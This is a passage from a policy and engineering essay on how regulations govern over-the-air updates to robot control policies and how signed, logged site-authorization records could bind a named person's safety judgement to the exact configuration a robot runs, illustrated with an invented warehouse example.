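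The manufacturer still has its other duties when an update is planned. Its original risk assessment must cover hazards that it could foresee from the ways the machine is intended to change its own behaviour. The machine may not act outside its defined task and movement space, and neither the machine nor its operators may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A manufacturer that has reason to think a machine breaks the rules must correct, withdraw or recall it. These duties make the manufacturer responsible, but they don't require a new decision about each update.

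Importers and distributors face a stricter test. Under Article 17, an importer counts as the manufacturer if it modifies a machine in a way that *might* affect compliance, with no exception for planned changes. A European company that imports humanoids and installs its own policies on them could therefore take on the manufacturer's full duties, even if no site has to add guards.

### UN Regulation 156 for vehicles

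The most detailed rules on update records cover road and farm vehicles. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) applies to cars, lorries, trailers, tractors and towed farm equipment that can receive software updates, but not to factory robots.

*UN Regulation No. 156* (Glama's copy of the text) requires a vehicle manufacturer to operate a software update management system, the set of procedures it uses to prepare, check and deliver updates. An approval authority assesses the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The authority can check the system at any time and withdraw the certificate. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, by a hash or similar data, and the relevant hardware. It must also be able to work out which other systems an update could affect.

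The regulation also uses an RX software identification number, or RXSWIN, where X is the number of another UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, for example, so R79SWIN identifies the software that matters for a car's steering approval. The RXSWIN changes when an update leads to a new or extended approval. A smaller update can leave it unchanged, but the manufacturer must still record in its own register the exact software versions that the RXSWIN covers.

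For every update, the manufacturer records:

- its purpose
- which vehicle systems or functions it may affect, and which of those have type approval
- whether it affects the approval requirements or parameters of those systems
- whether the manufacturer sought approval for it
- how and under what conditions the vehicle can install it
- confirmation that the installation will be safe and secure
- confirmation that the update passed verification and validation

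The manufacturer must also list the target vehicles and confirm that the update is compatible with their last known configuration. Under a similar rule for robots, the vendor could have caught the older gripper, provided its inventory included it. The manufacturer must also check whether existing test results still cover the vehicle after the change, a check that applies equally to a robot with new weights.

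The per-update record is good evidence that the manufacturer followed a procedure, but weaker evidence that anyone exercised judgement, because a confirmation that tests were passed needn't include a reviewer's name or the reasons those tests were enough. The regulation requires a named signatory on the manufacturer's declaration, but that person attests that the company has the necessary processes and will maintain them, so one signature can cover hundreds of updates.

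The rules for cars reasonably don't require a record of the site, because cars go almost anywhere. Requiring a record of the surroundings would be much more practical for a warehouse robot, which might spend years in one building.

### Changes to the vehicle rules in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the UN's vehicle forum voted 42 to 0 to adopt a new version of Regulation 156, the 01 series, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The new version revises the requirements for software identification numbers. According to the interpretation in a later document listed on the site, it requires a number for every approval assessed during an update to registered vehicles, unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. The document also proposes ending the duty to redeclare software versions after each change, on the grounds that other provisions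 would cover them.

One reason for this work is that regulators designed vehicle approval mainly for new vehicles. In slides from the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) called for harmonised national laws so that manufacturers could update cars already on the road in ways that affect their approval. Regulators were still discussing how to number such approvals in November 2025 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

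Another dispute concerns who should inspect the update system. In March 2026, Germany proposed that the authority that approves a vehicle should also certify the manufacturer's update system. It cited a case in which two authorities had split these tasks and had trouble with assessment and enforcement. The UK replied that the system covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would have major consequences for companies that use several authorities. By May, the UK had joined Germany, France, Luxembourg and the Netherlands in a proposal on the requirements for approval authorities.

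Other proposals would add software identification to regulations on braking, steering, automated driving and other subjects. All this should make it easier to tell which software a car was running and who had approved its type. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of the proposals don't mention recording the name of the person who judged an individual update safe.

China's mandatory standard GB 44496-2024 follows a similar design. It requires vehicle manufacturers to have an update management system, identify software versions and keep records of each update, and it sets tests for the vehicles themselves. It does not cover factory robots either, and it applies alongside China's separate scheme for filing and approving updates.

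### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains duties on logs, human oversight and modifications that could have applied directly to many robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed this for machinery. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Under the amended law, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation that reflect parts of the Act, and those additions must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's 2024 text shows what they may contain:

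| AI Act duty in the 2024 text | Must the Commission reflect it in the machinery rules? |
|---|---|
| The system automatically records events while it operates (Article 12) | Yes, where relevant |
| Its design lets people understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Yes, where relevant |
| The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months (Article 19) | Yes, where relevant |
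| The organisation using the system assigns trained people to oversee it, and keeps its own logs for at least six months (Article 26) | No |
| Whoever substantially modifies the system takes on the provider's duties (Article 25) | No, so Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation remains the main rule |

Human oversight here mostly concerns a system in use. A worker who can press a robot's stop button is overseeing it in this sense, but she hasn't approved its software.

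These duties apply only to high-risk AI. For machinery, this mainly means AI that is a safety component or is itself the machine, and the 2024 text covers such AI only if the product must also undergo an outside assessment. A learned detector that stops a robot when it detects a person is a clear candidate. A grasping policy is harder to classify. Under the July amendment, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks, and the preamble excludes systems intended solely for automation or better performance. But the definition still includes components whose failure endangers people, which could cover a policy that drops cartons beside a walkway.

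*Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*, a commentary in Social Europe, calls the decision to move machinery concerning, because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards and investigators need to be able to trace its failures. But the July law requires protection consistent with the AI Act, and the Act's own duties for this kind of product won't start before 2 August 2028 either. The stronger objection is that the list omits the duties of the organisation using the robot, so the Commission could write thorough requirements for manufacturers without requiring the site to record anything.

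Some robot software could fall under the AI Act for other reasons. If fleet-management software monitors workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour, the Act's employment rules could apply directly from 2 December 2027, including the duties of the employer that uses it. Those rules concern how the system treats workers and don't cover the physical clearance around a robot arm.

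### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products that can connect to another device or a network, so it should apply to nearly every robot that receives over-the-air updates. Under the text adopted in 2024, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

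From then on, manufacturers must document the product's cybersecurity risks, keep a list of its software components and fix vulnerabilities without delay. They must support the product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. The product must also be able to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data or changes to its functions, though the user can opt out. Manufacturers must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years or the support period, whichever is longer.

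The Act requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where this is technically feasible, which would let a robot site review urgent fixes more quickly.

Where appropriate, products must install security updates automatically by default, with a way to postpone them or opt out. This could conflict with site authorization, but the Act's preamble says automatic updates may not suit industrial settings, where they could interfere with operations. A robot manufacturer therefore has a good argument for waiting to install updates until the site is ready.

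The Act's definition of a substantial modification has no exception for planned changes. It covers any change after sale that affects compliance with the cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed the product. But the assessment is about attacks and vulnerabilities, so a patch could fix a vulnerability, meet every requirement of the Act and still make a robot arm stop later than before.

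### The rules compared

The table includes Regulation 156 because its record requirements are the most developed, even though it doesn't apply to factory robots. The AI Act column lists the duties in the 2024 text that the Commission may carry over into the machinery requirements, so the final requirements could differ.

| | Machinery Regulation | UN Regulation 156 | AI Act duties for machinery | Cyber Resilience Act |
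|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version identified** | Yes, for software needed for safe operation | Yes, for approved vehicle systems | Yes, in the technical documentation | Yes, with a list of components |
| **Change logged** | Yes | Yes, for each update | Partly, through event logs and documentation | Partly, for security |
| **Safety assessed** | Before sale, and after a substantial modification | Effect on approvals, plus verification and validation | Throughout the system's life | Cybersecurity risks only |
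| **Approver named** | Not for each update | Only for the management system | People who sign test reports | Not for each update |
| **Site named** | No | No | No | No |
| **Grounds kept** | Risk assessment and technical documentation | Purpose, effects and confirmation of tests | Risk management and test reports | Cybersecurity risk assessment |
| **Retention period** | Five years for the intervention and version log, one year for safety-decision data, ten years for documentation | For approval documents, ten years after production of the vehicle type ends | At least six months for logs | Ten years or the support period for documentation, whichever is longer |
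| **Who may inspect** | National authorities, on a reasoned request | The approval authority and its technical service | Probably the machinery authorities | Market surveillance authorities |

The table suggests that the records these rules require cover versions and processes better than a named person's judgement about one site. This is partly because product law governs whether a manufacturer may sell a machine across the whole EU, so we wouldn't expect it to cover details such as a walkway in one warehouse. The Machinery Regulation lets countries set their own requirements for protecting people who install or use machines.

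### Provisions that point the other way

Among the product rules, Article 18 of the Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a site authorization. After a substantial modification, an identified person or company must take responsibility for the safety of the particular machine, and the records must be kept for at least ten years. This could apply when an integrator installs a policy that the manufacturer did not foresee and that needs a new gate and changes to the safety controls. However, the responsible party may be a company rather than an individual, and most manufacturer updates will never trigger the article.

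An annex on technical documentation in the AI Act's 2024 text also requires the responsible people to date and sign all test reports, including reports on changes the provider planned in advance. The Commission may reflect this annex in the machinery rules. The signatures would identify someone who took responsibility for the tests of a particular policy, but would not identify anyone who knew which gripper a customer had.

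European workplace law, under Directive 2009/104/EC, requires employers to record the results of certain inspections of work equipment and keep them available to the authorities. If the equipment's safety depends on how it is installed, the employer must have a competent person inspect it after installation and again after assembly at a new location. If the equipment is exposed to conditions that could make it deteriorate dangerously, the employer must also arrange a special inspection after events that could jeopardise safety, such as "modification work".

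The directive dates from 2009, and it isn't clear whether changing a robot's weights over the air counts as modification work. If it does, a site could already have to record an inspection by a competent person after some updates. Even then, the directive doesn't require the record to identify the policy version or the tests the inspector saw.

The American rule on managing changes at chemical plants goes further, and shows that a regulator can require a documented decision about a single change at a single site. But the rule applies because of the chemicals, so it would not normally cover a warehouse robot that moves cartons.

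## What should an update record show?

A company can meet the legal minimums for version logs and still have no record of why anyone thought an update was safe for a particular building. It will usually have a deployment log. When an engineer pushes a policy to some of the robots at the site with the older grippers, the software might write a line like this:

```
2028-06-08 22:00  user=rchen  push policy-12  group=site17-C  5/5  success
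```

The line contains an account, a time, a version, a group of robots and a result. During an outage, an engineer can use it to quickly find what changed before the trouble began. But "success" means only that five robots received the file and started it. After an injury, nobody could tell from this line whether rchen had looked at any tests, whether anyone at the site knew about the push, or whether the policy had ever run with that gripper.

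An update record should let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct what the approver knew and why she decided as she did. It doesn't have to prove that she was right, since a careful person can approve an update that later hurts someone. But it should clearly distinguish a careful mistake from an update that went out without anyone judging whether it should.

### The questions behind the fields

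If a carton falls on someone, an outside investigator reading the record will want to know exactly what changed. A version number doesn't show this, so the record should contain a hash of each changed file and a sentence on how the robot should now move differently, such as "starts to lift sooner".

The update record should also describe the whole configuration. *Physical AI* notes in its comparison of robot hands that the same target position for a finger can produce different forces under different control modes, gains and effort limits. A log of target positions alone therefore doesn't establish what the hand did.

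The site field should include the address, the area, and the dated layout that the decision relied on, because someone can move a walkway without the address changing. The consequence class needs a written reason, since an update with the wrong class can skip review by the people who would have noticed the problem.

The record should separate the tests the vendor used to develop or choose the policy from those it kept aside to judge the result. Zhou and colleagues ask for this separation. If a vendor reports 100 trials without a failure but used 60 of them to choose among candidates, only the other 40 can be used to judge the result. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is then about 7% instead of 3%.

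The investigator also needs to know who decided, and whether that person was competent and independent enough to judge the update. A supervisor's competence depends on how well she knows the floor. Independence depends on whether the approver built the update and whether she earns more if it goes ahead.

The record should preserve the evidence as it stood when the approver made the decision, or at least a hash of it. Otherwise, a vendor could add a row saying "older gripper: not tested" after an accident and claim it had been there all along.

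The field for doubts may be the most useful one in the record, though it is also the one people will be most tempted to leave empty. It lets an investigator distinguish a risk that nobody noticed from one that somebody noticed and accepted. It also gives the next reviewer a place to start.

Conditions should be specific enough to check. A person can verify "keep the walkway gates locked while policy 12 is running", but "take care near the walkway" is too vague. A trial also needs an expiry date.

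Finally, the record has to continue after installation. Zhou and colleagues want records that link each version to the physical conditions, interventions and outcomes behind its safety assessment, so that people can check later changes against the assumptions behind earlier decisions. They want the outcomes to include near misses, missed failures, delays before someone intervened and whether recovery worked. *Physical AI* recommends recording the intended action and the measured response, and describes a human rescue as especially informative when the record includes what prompted it. It also recommends keeping faults visible if they are still open on the reporting date. Otherwise, the average repair time leaves out faults that nobody has managed to fix.

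### Separate entries for separate decisions

The update record should have separate entries, each with a name and date, for the decisions to keep a policy, to release it and to authorize it for a site. It should also list interventions during operation separately, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

Mixing these entries can make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a worker takes over 14 times in a week to save a slipping carton, and the robot finishes 98% of its picks. If the record leaves out the rescues, the policy appears to have completed all those picks on its own. Zhou and colleagues also want emergency stops kept separate from demonstrations of good behaviour. Otherwise, a training program might treat the stops as demonstrations and teach the next policy to freeze in the middle of a lift.

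If the record has separate entries for the site's decision and the vendor's, a site can refuse policy 12 while the vendor still uses it as the starting point for policy 13, and both decisions can be reasonable. The record for policy 13 should link to the refusal, because the new policy may have inherited policy 12's early lift.

### A completed record

The record below is invented. It concerns the hypothetical warehouse site where all 25 robots have the older gripper (revision A), beside a walkway.

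| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What changed? | Grasping policy 12 replaces policy 11. New weights only. The arm starts to lift sooner. Manifest hash 7c1e…a940 |
| On which configuration? | Gripper revision A, controller 4.2, wrist camera calibrated to within 1 mm |
| At which site? | Site 17, aisle C, layout of 29 May 2028. The walkway is 1.2 m from the robots |
| In which class? | Site assumption, because the risk assessment accepts the walkway on the grounds that drops are rare |
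| On what evidence? | 2,000 picks with gripper revision B, of which 60 failed, all kept aside for assessment. Revision A: not tested |
| Who released it? | T. Novak, test engineer at the vendor, not on the training team. Released for revision B, and for supervised trials only on revision A |
| Who decided for the site? | Ruth Petersen, floor supervisor, six years at the site, trained in update reviews. No bonus tied to picks |
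| What did she see? | Opened the test summary and four videos on 5 June, 09:10 to 09:41. Then walked aisle C and read the revision number on six grippers |
| What did she decide? | **Refused** for normal work. **Approved with conditions** for a trial on five robots |
| Why? | "All the grippers I checked are A and nobody has tested A. People walk past all day." |
| What did she doubt? | "In video 3 the carton looks loose as it starts to rise. Could be the carton." |
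| Under what conditions? | Night shift, walkway gates locked, cartons up to 12 kg. Stop at 31 failed picks within the first 250. Fall back to the complete policy 11 configuration |
| Until when? | 06:00 on 9 June 2028 |
| What happened? | Started on five robots at 22:00 on 8 June. Stopped at 23:05 after 31 failures in 163 picks. 22 cartons fell and nobody was in the aisle. Staff restored policy 11, checked the calibration and ran 50 test picks before normal work resumed |
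| What followed? | Slow-motion video showed the fingers closing 80 ms late. The vendor blocked policy 12 for revision A on 12 June |

The log line at the start of the section records this same push as a "success", although the update failed on nearly one pick in five.

An outsider can also find weaknesses in the judgement. Petersen read the revision number on six of the 25 grippers and relied on the vendor's inventory for the rest. The stopping rule seems sensible, since policy 11 fails on 5% of picks and would almost never fail 31 times in 250. But the trial used five robots on one night, so even a good result would have been little evidence of safety. The investigator can also check the conditions independently, for example by comparing the gate's log with the hours of the trial.

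### Which fields each class needs

Filling in all of this for a spelling correction would be absurd. With the four consequence classes described earlier, the fields could build up as follows:

| Field | No motion | Within limits | Site assumption | Safety function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change and hash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Class, with reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration | Software versions | Full | Full | Full |
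| Site | List of robots | The limits that each site authorized | Area and dated layout | Area and dated layout |
| Evidence | Test results, and why the part can't affect motion | Results for each configuration | Also the revised risk assessment and site trials | Also measurements of the protection |
| Named decision-maker | No, the release process is enough | Vendor reviewer | Vendor reviewer and site approver | Also an independent safety specialist |
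| Evidence seen, reasons and doubts | No | From the reviewer | From both | From all three |
| Conditions and expiry | No | The site's standing limits | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Installation result | Failures and interventions for each configuration | Also near misses at the site | Also a repeat measurement after installation |

The reason for an update's class matters most in the first column, because nobody else will look at the update. An auditor can test a reason like "The text file is on a separate computer that can't send motor commands", but can't test "Minor change".

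Companies should record the same fields for a refusal as for an approval, except the outcome. If they store only approvals, nobody can learn from the updates that reviewers stopped.

### Binding the decision to the robot

Even with a good update record, a robot can run a different file from the one recorded. A company can link the record to the file the robot runs through four technical steps, most of which software developers have already worked out for other purposes.

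**1. Hash the configuration.** The vendor lists the parts in a manifest and calculates one hash over the list:

*h* = *H*(weights ‖ prompts ‖ code ‖ settings ‖ firmware ‖ hardware revisions)

Here ‖ means "joined to". In practice, the manifest can contain a separate hash for each large file.

Calibration should be recorded differently, because a robot that recalibrates its camera each morning would get a new hash every time. *Physical AI* suggests specifying a calibration procedure and a tolerance for each robot. The manifest can contain both, and the robot can check that its values are within tolerance.

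The hash covers only what is in the manifest, so it will still match if a technician fits an old gripper and the robot still reports the new one. The record should therefore include Petersen's walk down the aisle.

**2. Sign a statement about that hash.** in-toto's *Statement layer specification* provides a suitable format. The open-source in-toto project develops ways to make verifiable claims about how people produce software. A statement has four parts:

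| Part | Under the specification | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Required. Identifies the format | in-toto statement, version 1 |
| Subject | Required. Contains hashes of what the statement covers | The manifest hash, 7c1e…a940 |
| Predicate type | Required. Identifies the kind of claim | Site authorization |
| Predicate | Optional. Contains the claim itself | Trial approved, site 17, five serial numbers, the conditions, the expiry time and a hash of the full record |

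Petersen signs this with her own key. The account that pushes updates must not be able to use that key.

Under the specification, software matches subjects only by hash, and a name is optional. The site therefore has to go in the predicate. If a statement lists several hashes of the same item, one match is enough, so a robot should ignore hashes from algorithms that attackers can break.

Robot companies would probably have to define the "site authorization" type themselves. The in-toto project accepts proposals for new types and describes its framework as still under development. Related types exist for software, such as one in the tool autogov for recording human review of source code.

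**3. The statement should go in an append-only log.** People can add entries to such a log but can't change, delete or reorder them without detection. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a proposed internet standard, defines a general design for logs of signed statements. A service checks the signature, applies its published rules, adds the statement and returns a signed receipt. The rules could require every site authorization to include a site and an expiry time, but the service couldn't tell whether the site was the right one.

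Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the arithmetic for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value remains, called the root. Suppose the log has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and Petersen's statement is entry 3. To prove that it is there, the log supplies three other hashes: *c* for entry 2, *g* for entries 0 and 1 together, and *l* for entries 4 to 6. A robot then calculates

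*x*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ entry 3)

*x*₂ = *H*(1 ‖ *c* ‖ *x*₁)

*x*₃ = *H*(1 ‖ *g* ‖ *x*₂)

root = *H*(1 ‖ *x*₃ ‖ *l*)

and compares the result with the root that the log signed. The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from passing off a combined hash as an entry. The proof grows slowly. If the vendor sends two updates a week to 40 sites and each site logs a decision on every one, the log gains 4,160 entries in a year, and a proof needs at most 13 hashes.

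The same structure can reveal changes to earlier entries. When the log had only four entries, its root was *x*₃. An auditor who saved that value needs only *l* to confirm that the seven-entry log still begins with the same four entries. If someone had since changed a refusal in entry 2 to an approval, the calculation would fail.

A dishonest log can show one history to the site and another to an inspector, so Laurie and colleagues conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. A vendor that runs its own log would be a poor choice for that role. To guard against a dishonest log, the site can compare roots with other sites or register the statement with a second service, which the design by Birkholz and colleagues allows.

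The other way to hide a refusal is not to log it. The log protects its entries but doesn't show when one is missing. If the vendor logs each numbered request for approval before the site answers, anyone who can read the log can see which requests have no answer.

People will also need to correct mistakes. In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, someone who changes their mind adds an amended statement about the same item, and different people can make conflicting statements about it. The log can therefore hold both the vendor's release and the site's refusal, and a later withdrawal doesn't erase the original approval.

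**4. Check before activation.** Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse website certificates that are not in a log, which would force the issuers to log them. A robot could treat updates in the same way. Before it activates a new configuration, it would:

1. calculate the hash of what it is about to run and compare it with the statement's subject
2. verify the signature against the keys of people whom the site has authorized to decide
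3. check that the statement is an approval, that it covers this site and serial number, and that it hasn't expired
4. verify the log's receipt
5. check the conditions that it can measure, and wait for a person to confirm the rest
6. activate the update at a safe stopping point and report the result

If any check fails, the robot keeps its current configuration, if that is still authorized, or stays out of service. When the policy runs on cloud servers, they need to make these checks too.

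The third check is easy to leave out. According to the developer blog Engineer in Tokyo, GitHub's tool for verifying statements about how a file was built finds the statement by the file's hash, checks the signature and compares the expected owner or repository, but doesn't need to use the statement's contents. A robot that did the same would accept an approval for another site, or even Petersen's refusal, which also has a valid signature and the right hash. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, has a tool that can also test a statement's contents against written rules, according to its documentation page *In-Toto Attestations*. A robot needs a similar test.

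Birkholz and colleagues designed receipts so that anyone can verify them without contacting the log. This suits robots on unreliable warehouse Wi-Fi. However, an offline robot won't receive notice of a withdrawn approval, which is a good reason to set short expiry times.

Someone also has to set the robot's site and change that setting when the robot moves to another one. An intruder who controls the robot's main software could skip all six steps, so the check should run in a protected component that an ordinary update can't alter.

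### What a signature can't prove

Even when all of this works, Petersen's signature doesn't prove that she used the key herself, read the test summary, understood it or felt free to refuse. A slide presentation on NIST's website calls signatures "a tool and a primitive, not an answer".

In an example from the Sigstore documentation, the tool confirms that it has validated the claims, the signature and the certificates. It then prints the signed content, in which the data field contains only the word "foo". The tool is working correctly, because it is not designed to check whether the signed content justifies anything.

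Build systems also sign statements automatically. According to slides from FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers, GitHub's build statements use workload identities instead of human ones. Such a signature is suitable for showing which automated process built a file, but it doesn't belong in the "approved by" field.

The free-text fields are better evidence of thought, especially when they contain facts that the vendor didn't supply. Petersen could have copied the words "not tested", but she probably had to look at the grippers to learn their revision numbers. Even this isn't proof, because a language model can write forty plausible, differently worded reasons in a minute. An auditor should therefore give more weight to details that someone can check.

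### An auditor's tests

An auditor with thousands of records needs a way to choose which ones to examine closely. Software can run these six tests on all of them:

| Warning | What may have happened | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The approval is dated after activation | Someone completed the file afterwards | The network was down, or a clock was wrong |
| Many sites give identical reasons | Supervisors copied an answer | The sites have the same layout, or the form offers standard phrases |
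| One account approves updates at two places at once | Staff share a password | A supervisor covered two sites remotely |
| Nobody opened the evidence | The reviewer approved without looking | She read a printout, or a colleague's screen |
| There are no refusals | Review is a formality | The updates were good, or sites settled problems by phone before the formal request |
| The robot's hash differs from the approved one | Someone installed an unapproved version | A technician replaced a part, or a file became corrupted |

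A calculation shows why none of these is proof on its own. Suppose that 5% of approvals are careless. Nobody opens the evidence for 80% of the careless ones, but the same is true of 10% of the careful ones, because some reviewers use printouts. The chance that an approval with unopened evidence was careless is

(0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

With these invented figures, the warning makes it six times as likely that the reviewer was careless, but she probably wasn't. This pattern is common when most people are careful. The auditor should ask her what the evidence showed before drawing any conclusion.

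In the design by Birkholz and colleagues, the registration time is when the service added the statement to the log. If Petersen signs at 09:50 while the warehouse is offline, the log might not register her statement until noon, so a late registration doesn't show that she signed late. But if the robot's check requires a receipt, the robot shouldn't have activated the update before noon. If it did, the auditor should find out who bypassed the check.

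An absence of refusals is more suspicious when there have been more reviews. In the earlier example of graded review, the reviewer held 13 of 100 updates. At that rate, a supervisor who reviews ten updates a year has about a 25% chance of refusing none, so one supervisor's unbroken run of approvals is little cause for suspicion. Across 40 sites and 400 reviews, we would expect about 52 refusals, and having none would be very hard to explain by luck. Planting faults in some updates could then test whether the reviewers can catch a bad one.

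A hash mismatch calls for faster action than the other warnings. The company should take the robot out of service if it can stop safely, then compare the manifests part by part. A replaced gripper can cause a mismatch without any misconduct, but the robot is still running a configuration nobody approved.

Reviewers who know about these tests can learn to pass them without reading the evidence, for example by leaving it open during lunch. The auditor should therefore also pick some records at random, visit the sites involved and ask the people who signed to explain their decisions.

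### Objections to keeping such records

Company lawyers may object that written doubts will be used against the company after an accident. Petersen's note about the loose carton would look terrible if someone had approved normal work anyway. The worry is reasonable, and it could lead reviewers to write "none" every time. But a company that keeps no record of its reasons would also struggle to show that it took care. In the example, the note helps the site by showing that Petersen noticed a risk and kept people away from it. The entry "revision A: not tested" also protects her, since the vendor couldn't later claim that she had ignored a test result. Managers can help by promising not to discipline anyone for recording an honest doubt, though they can't control how a court will treat it.

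Worker privacy is a harder problem because the record names a supervisor and tracks which files she opened, and its videos may show people who never agreed to appear. An append-only log makes this worse because nobody can delete an entry. Birkholz and colleagues tell people who submit statements to review any personal information carefully, and let them sign a hash of the content instead of sending the content itself. A company could keep names and videos in ordinary storage, with a deletion date, and put only hashes in the log. It should add a long random number to each item before hashing it. Otherwise someone could recover a five-digit staff number in under a second by hashing all 100,000 possibilities. The company should also agree with workers that the viewing data is for auditing updates, not for measuring how fast anyone works.

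Vendors may be unwilling to reveal their weights or test methods to customers, some of whom also buy from competitors. A hash identifies a file without disclosing it, so vendors don't have to publish either. They can show the detailed tests to an inspector or independent assessor under a confidentiality agreement. But a vendor can't reasonably keep the tested conditions secret from the site, since Petersen couldn't have made her decision without knowing which gripper the vendor used. A hash can't restore test files that the vendor loses or claims to have lost, so an independent party should hold a copy for as long as the record has to last. Some information will leak anyway. Birkholz and colleagues note that the pattern of entries can reveal the order in which a company built and signed its software.

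Keeping these records shouldn't take too much paperwork, because software can fill in most of the fields, including the hashes, versions, serial numbers, times and installation results. Petersen has to write her decision, reasons, doubts and conditions, which might take ten minutes per review. With ten reviews a year at each of 40 sites, that comes to about 67 hours a year for the whole fleet. A longer form would probably produce worse records, because people who face thirty boxes tend to copy what they wrote last time. A company should remove any field that it finds nobody uses in audits or later reviews.
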